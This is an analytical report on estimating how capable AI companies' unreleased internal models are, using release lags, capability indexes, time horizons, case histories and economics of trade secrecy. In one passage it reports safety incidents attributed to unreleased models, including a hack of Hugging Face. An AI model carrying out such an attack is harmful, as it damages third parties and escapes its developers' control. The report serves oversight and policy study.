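# Estimating the Capabilities of Unreleased AI Models from Outside the Companies That Hold Them

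## What exactly are outsiders trying to estimate?

A company that trains an AI model can use it for months before anyone else does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell the most capable models, but all three hold better models than the ones they sell, and some models that such companies train never go on sale. An internal-only model is a trained model that its developer uses but has not made available to the public. Governments, researchers and rival firms want to know how good these models are. They usually cannot test them, so they have to rely on outside evidence, such as the company's hiring, publications, chips and financial accounts. Economists have dealt with a similar problem for decades in studying improvements that firms make to their own methods and never sell.

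Most known uses of internal models involve building more AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". The uses it describes include writing the software that trains and runs models, generating and curating training data, and helping to design chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes daily practice in unusual detail. In January, the company's researchers mostly had agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor) write research and infrastructure code. By August they also relied on agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs, though hardly at all for high-level planning. Results were still uneven two months later, when *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents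 finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and failed about three quarters of complex coding tasks related to running models.

Companies also use models to test other models. OpenAI had a model judge whether its agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Some internal models exist mainly to be tested. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists models without safety guardrails and models that developers have deliberately tuned to maximise dangerous capabilities.

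### A process until somebody sells it

A product innovation is a new or better thing that a firm sells. A process innovation is a new or better way of making something, which the firm uses internally. For example, in the 1950s the British glassmaker Pilkington developed a way of making flat glass by floating molten glass on a bath of molten tin. Plate glass had needed grinding and polishing on both sides, but float glass came off the tin already smooth. The buyer of a shop window got much the same window as before. The new process changed the cost and effort of making it, which nobody could see by looking at the window. Pilkington later licensed the method to other glassmakers, so the process also became something it sold.

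Like the tin bath, a model that a company keeps for its own research is a process innovation. It changes how the company makes its next model, its software and its chips, and customers see only those products. When the company releases the model, it becomes a product innovation, even though the model itself hasn't changed. In early September 2026, just after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, called it "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" and wrote that the jump in productivity had brought some product plans forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reproduces the post. Sottiaux was promoting a new product in launch week and gave no measurements, but the effect described is how a process innovation works, with customers seeing products arrive early but not seeing why.

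### Four gaps under one name

People who say that a company is "six months ahead of what it sells" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The capability gap is the difference in ability, on a given date, between a company's best internal model and the best model the public can use, which may well come from a competitor. A company can therefore have an unreleased model but no capability gap, if a competitor already sells one that is at least as good.

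Release lag is the time from a model's first internal use to its public release. Outsiders learn the end date from the announcement, but the start date is harder to determine. OpenAI was running training experiments on Astra in July, and *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) puts the start of the rollout in the first days of September, but neither date establishes when staff began using the model for their own work. A model that is never released has no release lag, even if it creates a large capability gap.

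Converting a gap in months into a gap in capability requires knowing how fast models are improving. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has measured a different gap in both time and capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or by 8 points on Epoch's capability index, which is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the closed models had been improving half as fast, the same four months would have equalled about 4 points.

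That speed can differ between companies and from year to year. The usual measure is the acceleration factor, the current rate of capability progress divided by an earlier baseline rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the nonprofit evaluator got access to the company, estimates this factor. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it put the rate at roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. A factor of two does not mean that the internal model is twice as good as the public one, because a company could double its pace and still release every model on the day it was ready.

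Outsiders may also be trying to estimate a gap in use, where staff run the same model that customers have but with far more computing power. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of model output a day, at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The research organisation as a whole ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Udinmwen reported that by November the top researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day. In *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, Mink rightly treats early access and large budgets as separate advantages, since a rich enough customer could close a gap in use by spending more but could not buy a model that is not for sale.

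In practice, a better model and more copies of it are used together. When OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, it credited an unreleased model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" and, as Liberty notes, on the order of 10,000 agents working at once. Someone who has only the proof cannot tell how much of the result is due to the better model and how much to the number of agents.

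### Two yardsticks

Outsiders mostly state the capability gap on one of two scales. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a model, which it fits from many benchmarks, that is, standard sets of test tasks. The technique comes from educational testing, where pupils sit different exams and somebody still wants to rank them all. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and links them by

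expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to those two. How much a ten-point gap changes the expected score depends on the benchmark's slope. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of about 145, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. Going from 140 to 150 raises a model's expected score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

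The founding paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that its main simplification, a single number, does not cleanly capture what a model can do. In its data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the images. This limitation matters more for hidden models than for public ones, because a company could tune a model for its own research and make it much better at that work while its score on a general index rose only modestly.

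An internal-only model usually has no public benchmark scores and therefore no ECI. Those scores are the index's only input, and Epoch requires at least four in the informative middle range before it rates a model. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, which includes unreleased models, and OpenAI includes an "OpenAI ECI" in the November instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026).

The other scale is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve for the chance of success against the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty,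 not how long the model can work alone, and models typically finish such tasks several times faster than people. The 50% success rate applies to tasks of that length as a group, not to each task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks around that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

Hours are easier to picture than index points, but they don't measure capability evenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AIs barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Long horizons are hard to estimate because there are too few long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities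 (again)*, gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. An unreleased model with three times that horizon would fall within the interval. Cotra, who works at METR, also doubts that the concept holds for tasks of several weeks, because people can split most projects of that size into shorter pieces.

Neither scale measures ordinary messy work very well. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, and that the professionals it timed have about as much context as a new hire. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from the ECI with what OpenAI and Google had measured on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Epoch AI tried six models on its own office tasks in November 2026, and none, including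 the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of an employee. So a 30-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do 30 hours of a researcher's job. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more reliable, since much of the error affects both. Neither scale measures the gap in use, which is how many copies of a model a company runs and what it has learned to do with them.

### From a lag to a gap

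If the time horizon doubles every d months, and a company's public models lag its internal ones by L months on the same trend, then the internal horizon is 2^(L/d) times the public one. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, found a doubling time of about 7 months since 2019. At that rate, a 6-month lag makes the internal horizon 2^(6/7), or about 1.8, times the public one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest doubling time as about 3.6 months. With the same lag, the internal horizon is now 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, times the public one.

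| Release lag | Internal horizon as a multiple of public, doubling every 7 months | Same, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 |

When the public has a model with a 10-hour horizon, a six-month lag means the company's internal model has a horizon of about 18 hours at the old pace of progress and about 32 hours at the new one. The faster pace widens the gap even though the lag is the same. To keep the gap where it was, the company would have had to cut its lag to about three months.

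The doubling time is the more reliable of the two inputs, since the lag is usually a guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. A systematic error in those human times could still shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

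The calculation also assumes that internal models follow the same trend as public ones, only earlier. METR fits that trend mostly to public models. It publishes an estimate once a model is out, and it cautions against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models. The public trend depends on how fast companies release their models as well as how fast they improve them. If a company cuts its lag from six months to three over a year, the public receives fifteen months of internal progress in twelve, and the public trend looks 25% faster than the internal one. If the lag grows from three months to six, the public receives only nine months of progress, and the trend looks 25% slower while the company is holding more back. The measured speed-up also covers fewer kinds of work than a single doubling time suggests. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics,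 where a computer can check the answer, and cautions that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### Why governments want the number

The most direct reason to estimate the capabilities of unreleased models is warning time. Some company's internal model may already be able to do what public models will do next spring, and a government that watches only released models finds out late by the length of that lag. Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, argue that internal models will be the first to develop abilities useful for cyberattacks and for designing bioweapons. They also regard the hidden models as a security weakness. The capability gap is the most useful figure for judging the risk of theft, because it measures what a thief would gain over simply buying access to a public model. The gap in use matters less, since someone who steals a model does not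 also get the data centres.

The remaining reason is legal. If a rule takes effect only when a company releases a model, the company can use the model during the release lag without being subject to that rule. Stix and colleagues warn of a "serious blind spot" if policymakers continue to look only at what companies release.

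## How large were the gaps that later came to light?

Outsiders usually learn about a hidden model later, when the company releases it, publishes something the model produced, or has to explain an accident. Since 2022, enough information has come out about six models to give dates for at least part of the time each spent inside its company.

### Six models and their dates

OpenAI's GPT-4 has the simplest record. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, according to the system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) that comes with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It released the model about seven months later, on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). OpenAI tested and improved the model during those months, so the March version differed slightly from the August one. The end of training also only approximates the date when staff first used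 the model.

The gap usually given for o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, is ten months, counted from the date of a leak. On 23 November 2023 Hetzner (2023) relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a worrying discovery in a secret project named Q*. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. Buck's *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes Q* to be the same line of work and concludes that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. That figure is fair for the method, which may be older, but doubtful for the model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q** says that Q* could solve only grade-school problems at the time, and also carried a report that the board never received the letter. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports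 that by its release o1 scored among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying exam for the mathematics olympiad. OpenAI had a model that good for some of the ten months, but outsiders do not know how many.

The next hidden model came to light on 19 July 2025, when OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. A three-person team had begun the project only a few months earlier, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that people at companies like OpenAI usually know what the best models can do "months before anyone else", but that this result was "brand new" and had surprised many colleagues. Outsiders therefore heard of the result about as early as many OpenAI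 staff did.

Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad* reported that OpenAI did not expect to release that level of mathematical ability for several months. The Decoder later reported that Jerry Tworek, a researcher at the company, had promised a "much better version" in the coming months. That version would be a different model, so the one used for the olympiad may never have been released.

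Claude Mythos Preview is the only one of the six with an exact start date for internal use. Anthropic staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour safety review, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic published the card six weeks later, on 7 April, but limited access to the model to selected partners, for defensive security work. Customers in general got a comparable model on 9 June, fifteen weeks after internal use began, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

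Even then, the gap closed only partly. According to a second Anthropic *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a stronger successor to Mythos Preview that only vetted partners can use, but Fable 5's safeguards send cybersecurity requests to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8 at cybersecurity work but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. So in June the models available to customers caught up with Mythos Preview at most tasks but remained well behind it at hacking, the skill that had led Anthropic to hold it back.

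According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), the last two models were still unreleased on 24 November 2026. One is the version of Claude used in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November. His timeline of the work, summarised in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), runs from 6 October to 16 November. But Anthropic had already described work on a related problem by an "unreleased research version of Claude" on 10 August. If that was the same model, its lag had reached fifteen weeks by the date of Mills's article. If it was a different one, outsiders can confirm a lag of only about six weeks.

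The other is an OpenAI model that helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. OpenAI published the results on 6 October, so staff must have been using the model before then, perhaps since September, if the Navier–Stokes work that month used the same model.

| Model | Earliest known date | What happened then | General release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | Training finished | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
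| o1 | November 2023 | Press reports of Q* | 12 September 2024 (preview) | About 10 months for the method, probably less for the model |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | Gold-medal result | Unclear | Several months or more |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | First internal use | None; the stronger Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 | 3.5 months to the successor |
| Claude model behind the Riemann proof | 10 August or early October 2026 | First published result, or start of work on the proof | None by 24 November 2026 | At least 3.5 months, or at least 6 weeks |
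| OpenAI model behind the October proofs | 6 October 2026 | Publication of results | None by 24 November 2026 | At least 7 weeks |

The measured lag fell from seven months for GPT-4 in 2023 to three and a half for Mythos Preview in 2026, but part of the fall may come from counting GPT-4's lag from the end of training and Mythos Preview's from the first internal use. Start dates based on published results are always too late, because the model has to do the work before anyone can publish it.

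Averaging only the completed lags leaves out the models that companies are still holding, some of them perhaps for a long time, so the average may be too low. The table also omits any model that a company never released, never used in published work and never had an accident with.

### What insiders know

Buck mainly wanted to estimate how far ahead insiders are in general. Buck, who works outside the big companies, imagines choosing between a job at one of them, with everything an employee there gets to know, and a crystal ball that shows what Buck would otherwise learn n months later. Buck guesses that the two would be equally useful at n = 2.5. The median answer among the company staff Buck asked was similar, though Buck would like to see a proper survey.

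This figure covers everything that would help a person make AI safer, so it shouldn't be read as a release lag. Buck ranks knowledge of how companies train and safeguard their models above knowledge of what the models can do. The outsider in this comparison is a well-connected researcher who hears the rumours and talks to company staff all the time. A civil servant who relies on press releases would be further behind. Employees mostly learn their own company's secrets and have to wait for everyone else's. They can also misjudge what they have, as when ChatGPT's success surprised the people who had built it.

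On capabilities alone, Buck thought that the insiders' lead had become small. GPT-4 and o1 were the big exceptions. Since then competition had pushed companies to release models soon after training and testing them, and OpenAI could probably no longer afford to sit on a leading model for seven months. Buck's latest example is Mythos Preview, where outsiders at least got test results one month after internal use began. (By Anthropic's dates it was six weeks.)

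*My picture of the present in AI*, a set of best guesses from the start of April 2026, implies a gap of similar size. It puts the time horizon at 80% reliability at a bit over an hour for the best public models and a bit under two hours for the best internal ones. That difference is somewhat less than a doubling, or about three months of progress if the 80% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found for the 50% horizon.

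By the autumn, there were reports of a larger gap. Mills, writing for the news outlet Axios, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than the ones they sell and that many employees no longer believe it would be safe to release them. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

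The accounts of two dozen sources at or around two rival companies are some evidence, and neither company denies having such models in the replies that Mills quotes. But the sources are anonymous, and people worried enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical of the staff. "Far more powerful" is also imprecise. It might describe a model with twice the time horizon of public models, which at the current pace is a lead of only a few months.

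Buck had expected that lags might lengthen again, but because a company whose AI was speeding up its own research might pull so far ahead that its rivals no longer pressured it to release. The sources in Mills's article instead describe two rivals hesitating at the same time over safety. Competition may still be shortening the lag for models that companies decide to sell, so Buck and Mills can both be right. But the 2.5-month figure is best read as a guess about the spring of 2026, and it is a poor guide to the lag for models that companies hesitate to release.

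### What one public success proves

Most of what the public knows about the autumn models comes from their mathematical results. A verified result shows that a model can do something at least once, with the computing power and human help used in that attempt. This gives a lower bound on the model's peak ability, which is much less informative than an estimate of how good the model is.

If a model solves 1% of the open problems that researchers give it, and they try it on 300 problems, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. (For a success rate p and n independent attempts, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n.) If the company announces the success but not the failures, outsiders cannot distinguish this model from one that succeeds half the time. Hundreds of solved problems, as in October, rule out a single lucky success, but outsiders would still need the number of attempts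 to calculate the success rate and the computing bill to calculate the cost.

Estimating the gap requires an upper limit on what public models can do as well as a lower bound on what the hidden model can do. Public models have produced famous results too. In July 2026 Fable 5, which was already public, settled the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1939 (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). The same month another public model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, proved a 50-year-old conjecture about graphs. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, its users had told it to work for at least eight hours, and it finished in one. Someone who had seen only the theorems might have suspected a secret model in both cases. To establish a gap, somebody has to give a public model the same problem, with a similar budget and similar help, and see it fail.

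Outsiders also need a way to check a claimed success. In December 2024 OpenAI claimed that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch AI ran its own test, o3 got about 10%. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* recalled the episode in 2025 and pointed out that nobody could independently test the olympiad model until OpenAI released it.

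The Riemann proof does not have this weakness. Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who develop the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as their library states it, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, that found no errors.

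These checks show that the proof is correct, but not how it was produced, which an outsider would need to know to judge the model. Alpöge contributed a good deal. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge describes lining up two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and guiding the work to the right analogous case, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline also begins with a result that OpenAI, a competitor, had announced on 6 October. So the lower bound applies to Claude working with an expert mathematician, a competitor's recent idea and however much computing power Claude and Alpöge used.

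Anthropic's experiment in August shows how much such conditions could matter. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents (further instances of Claude working on parts of the problem). Claude's output over the two sessions came to 31 million tokens (word fragments). It did not prove the hypothesis, but it improved on decades-old work on a related problem. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland as saying that Claude was now "capable of doing interesting mathematical research".

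Few outsiders took this as a sign that a proof was near. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Just before the November announcement, the expected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was still around 2035, although Mowshowitz notes that some forecasters had probably not updated their numbers. A Claude model estimated the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%.

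The proof came about three months after Sumner's experiment, and the published results fit two explanations of the hidden gap. Alpöge may have used the same model as Sumner, in which case the August result set the bound far too low, because the model already had much of the ability and nobody had drawn it out. Or Anthropic may have trained a better model in between, in which case the August bound may have been fair at the time and later gone out of date.

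The Riemann proof is stronger evidence than the October results in one respect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had spent decades naming this problem in advance as the one to watch. Anthropic therefore could not have picked it after finding that it was easy for AI. That answers the worry about how the problem was chosen, but not about how many attempts failed or what they cost.

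Yudkowsky also expects the methods to carry over to anything that people can definitely test, including work on making AI better. How far they carry over depends on how much of that work has a clear test. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that in April AI could already often complete easily checked tasks that would take the best human experts months. It also guesses that on a more typical engineering task inside Anthropic, the best internal model matched a company engineer only up to about five hours of work. A Lean proof is about as easy to check as work can be, so the Riemann result reveals a lot about the model at its best but rather little about how reliably it does everyday research.

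Accidents give outsiders a less flattering sample of a model's abilities than announced theorems do, because the company doesn't select them and no expert is helping the model perform well. Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Such an incident also gives a lower bound on what a hidden model can do outside a staged demonstration. However, accidents over-represent hacking and other skills that do visible damage, and a company can keep quiet about an accident on its own computers much more easily than about one on somebody else's.

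## Why do firms hide process innovations, and which ones show anyway?

A firm can keep a new process inside its factory and doesn't have to advertise it. It has to show a new product to its customers, though, and any rival can buy one and take it apart. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, point out that secrecy about a product is undesirable as well as difficult, because the firm wants to advertise the product and get it to customers.

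But a firm that can hide a method could also sell it, as Pilkington eventually did with float glass. Economists have worked out why firms so often keep the method secret instead, and their answers give outsiders some idea of which improvements firms are likely to hide.

### Why a method pays best at home

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) treats an invention as information and argues that information is hard to sell. Buyers cannot tell what a method is worth until they know it, and by then they have it for free. Anyone who pays for it can pass it on at almost no cost and undercut the seller. Patents help only partly, because nobody can define the boundaries of an idea precisely. The inventor can instead keep the method secret and profit from using it.

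How much an inventor gains from a process innovation depends on how competitive the market is. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p, and an invention cuts the cost of a unit from 70 to 60. If many firms compete, the price is 70 and they sell 30 units in total. An inventor who can charge them 10 a unit for the method collects 300. A monopolist would sell only 15 units, at 85 each, for a profit of 225. With the invention, it would sell 20 units at 80 each for a profit of 400, a gain of 175. Arrow concluded that competition gives the stronger incentive to cut costs, because a monopolist sells fewer units and its new profit partly replaces one it already had.

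That holds only if the inventor can collect the gain. If rivals copy the method for free, they bid the price down to 60 and the inventor gets nothing. But an inventor that keeps the method secret and has the capacity to serve the whole market can charge just under 70 and earn nearly the same 300.

Capacity is also central to *Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries* (Cohen and Klepper, 1996), which starts from the idea that process innovations are harder to sell on their own than product innovations and bring the firm less growth. A firm therefore profits from a better process mainly by applying it to its existing output. A method that saves a dollar a unit is worth $1 million a year to a firm that makes a million units a year and $10 million to one that makes ten million, though the research may have cost both the same.

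For an AI company that keeps a model to itself, the relevant output is its own research. A way to train models with 10% less computing power saves a company $10 million if it spends $100 million on training, or $1 billion if it spends $10 billion. This suggests that the companies with the largest research budgets have the most valuable hidden improvements.

The economist David Teece made the related argument in 1986 that an innovation's value to its owner often depends heavily on the capabilities of the firm that exploits it (as summarized in Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000, *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*). EMI, a British company, sold the first CT scanners in the 1970s and lost the market to firms that were better at selling and servicing hospital equipment. A research model is worth most to a company that has the chips, the data and the staff to act on what it produces.

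### Why the largest improvements may stay hidden

*Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) models a firm that has found a cheaper way to produce and a rival that has not. Only the innovator knows how low its new cost is. The innovator decides whether to patent and how much of the method to reveal, the rival decides whether to copy what it can see, and then both firms choose how much to produce. If the rival copies a patented method, a court may make it pay damages, averaging a share g of its revenue.

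A rival that copies a patented method, and so produces q units at a cost of s each, earns

(p − s)q − gpq = (1 − g)(p − s/(1 − g))q,

where p is the market price. It therefore behaves as if its unit cost were s/(1 − g). Suppose that the old method costs 100 a unit and that patents are weak, with g at 0.1. Copying a method that costs 95 is then like producing at about 106, so the rival stays with the old one. The innovator can safely patent this small improvement and reveal all of it. It even wants to, because a rival that knows it faces a cheaper producer will cut back its own output.

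Copying a method that costs 50, however, is like producing at about 56, so the rival will copy it and risk paying damages. For medium-sized improvements, the innovator patents anyway, reveals only part of the method, and collects damages that work much like a licence fee. For the largest improvements, if patents are weak enough, the cost advantage is worth more than the damages, so the innovator gives up the patent and relies on secrecy. The rival can then infer from the missing patent that the improvement is large.

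A firm may still choose to reveal something about a process innovation. In 1913 Ford encouraged publicity for its moving assembly line, which it had not patented. Anton and Yao suggest that Ford may have wanted competitors to know how cheaply it could build cars. Hall, Helmers and colleagues (2014) add, in their review of this literature, *The Choice between Formal and Informal Intellectual Property*, that Ford revealed too little for anyone to imitate the line fully. They also doubt that Ford could have patented it.

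OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements of mathematical proofs in the autumn of 2026 look rather like Ford's publicity. They showed competitors, investors and possible recruits how strong the companies' unreleased models were, without sharing the models or explaining how to train them. Outsiders may therefore hear about very large improvements soonest, while learning the least about them.

The main weakness of Anton and Yao's model is that the rival does no research of its own. Hall and colleagues describe later models in which both firms are looking for the same invention. An innovator that keeps its invention secret then risks the other firm patenting it first, so patenting can be the better choice even if a patent protects slightly less well than secrecy. One of these models reverses Anton and Yao's result, with firms patenting large innovations and leaving small ones unpatented because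 of filing costs. Hall and colleagues think this fits reality much better. AI companies work on the same problems at the same time, so Anton and Yao's conclusion is a reason to suspect that these companies have large secrets, but not strong evidence that they do.

### What research managers reported

Two large American surveys asked managers how firms protect their innovations. For the 1983 Yale survey, Levin and colleagues got answers from 650 research managers in 130 lines of manufacturing. The managers rated how well several methods protected the competitive advantage of new processes and products, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). They answered for their industry in general, so that nobody had to reveal an employer's practices.

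Cohen and colleagues ran the Carnegie Mellon survey in 1994. They approached 3,240 manufacturing research labs, received 1,478 replies and analysed 1,165 after excluding the smallest firms. They asked, more concretely, for the percentage of the lab's innovations over the past three years for which each means had effectively protected the firm's competitive advantage.

| Means of protection | Yale, products (1–7) | Yale, processes (1–7) | Carnegie Mellon, products | Carnegie Mellon, processes |
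|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 4.33 | 3.52 | 34.8% | 23.3% |
| Secrecy | 3.57 | 4.31 | 51.0% | 50.6% |
| Lead time | 5.41 | 5.11 | 52.8% | 38.4% |

In the Yale survey, respondents rated secrecy as more effective than patents for protecting processes but less effective for products, as the theory predicts. The Carnegie Mellon results fit the theory less neatly, because secrecy protected about half of the innovations of either kind. But patents and lead time protected a smaller share of processes than of products, so secrecy was clearly the most effective protection for processes. Cohen and colleagues say patents scored low for processes because it is hard to catch a competitor using a patented process out of sight.

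Secrecy about products had also become far more common between the surveys. Of the 33 industries that Cohen and colleagues could compare, none ranked secrecy first or second for protecting products in 1983, but 24 did in 1994. The researchers don't know why. The line between visible products and hidden processes seems to move over time, and it also varies by industry. Secrecy protected 76% of process innovations in one group of chemical firms, 58% in semiconductors and 20% in printing and publishing.

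Neither survey covered software companies, and neither can test the claim that firms hide their largest improvements. The Carnegie Mellon percentages give the share of innovations, not weighted by their value. As Cohen and colleagues note, secrecy might protect only 10% of a firm's innovations and still protect 90% of their total value.

### When the law made secrecy safer

A change in the law provides evidence that does not depend on managers' opinions. From 1981, nearly every American state adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which in most of them strengthened firms' rights against people who steal or leak their secrets. Ganglmair and Reimers (2019), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, used the different adoption dates and data on about 1.45 million patents to estimate how stronger protection affected patenting. On their index of protection, which runs from 0 to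 1, a full-point rise cut the number of process patents within a given technology by 11.9%. Product patents fell by 1.4%, too little to distinguish from zero. The act raised the index by 0.42 in the average state, which implies a fall of about 5% in process patents.

Ganglmair and Reimers conclude that firms kept more of their less visible inventions secret. They cannot observe the secrets themselves, but the alternative explanation, that firms invented fewer processes, is unlikely because safer secrets should, if anything, encourage research into processes.

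The finding supports the theory in general but applies less clearly to AI. Firms shifted away from process patents mainly in technologies such as chemicals, where they tend to choose either a patent or secrecy. The shift was close to zero in complex technologies such as semiconductors and telecommunications, where firms often use both, and it was weaker for large firms than for small ones. The big AI companies are large firms with a complex technology, so a change in their patenting might be weak evidence of how much they hide.

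### How secrets get out

According to *Secrecy and Patents*, trade-secret law does not protect against accidental disclosure, independent discovery or reverse engineering. A process therefore stays hidden only as long as the people who know it keep quiet, nobody else discovers it, and nobody can work it out from the product.

Secrets often leak through the people who know them. Arrow listed employees who change firms as one way information spreads. Hall and colleagues mention the maker of Thomas's English Muffins, which reportedly splits its recipe so that only seven employees know every step. The company went to court when one of the seven accepted a job with a competitor. In American trade-secret cases, the accused are mostly business partners and current or former employees, though this may partly be because theft by strangers is harder to prove.

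A process innovation affects a firm's costs and output even when the firm keeps the method secret. Somebody with Pilkington's accounts, for example, could have noticed that it no longer paid for grinding and polishing without knowing how it had eliminated those steps. Larger savings are harder to hide, unless the firm spends them on something equally hard to see, such as more research.

### Selling the model or keeping it

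Customers can test what a released AI model can do, but they learn much less about its training method, which remains a process innovation.

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from the leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They asked the researchers what companies would do with models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep such models internal, 20% expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government.

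The most common argument for withholding a model, which came up in 12 interviews, was that selling it would help competitors. A rival AI company could use a purchased model to do its own research, whereas a rival glassmaker gained nothing from buying Pilkington's windows. This argument is strongest for the models that are best at AI research.

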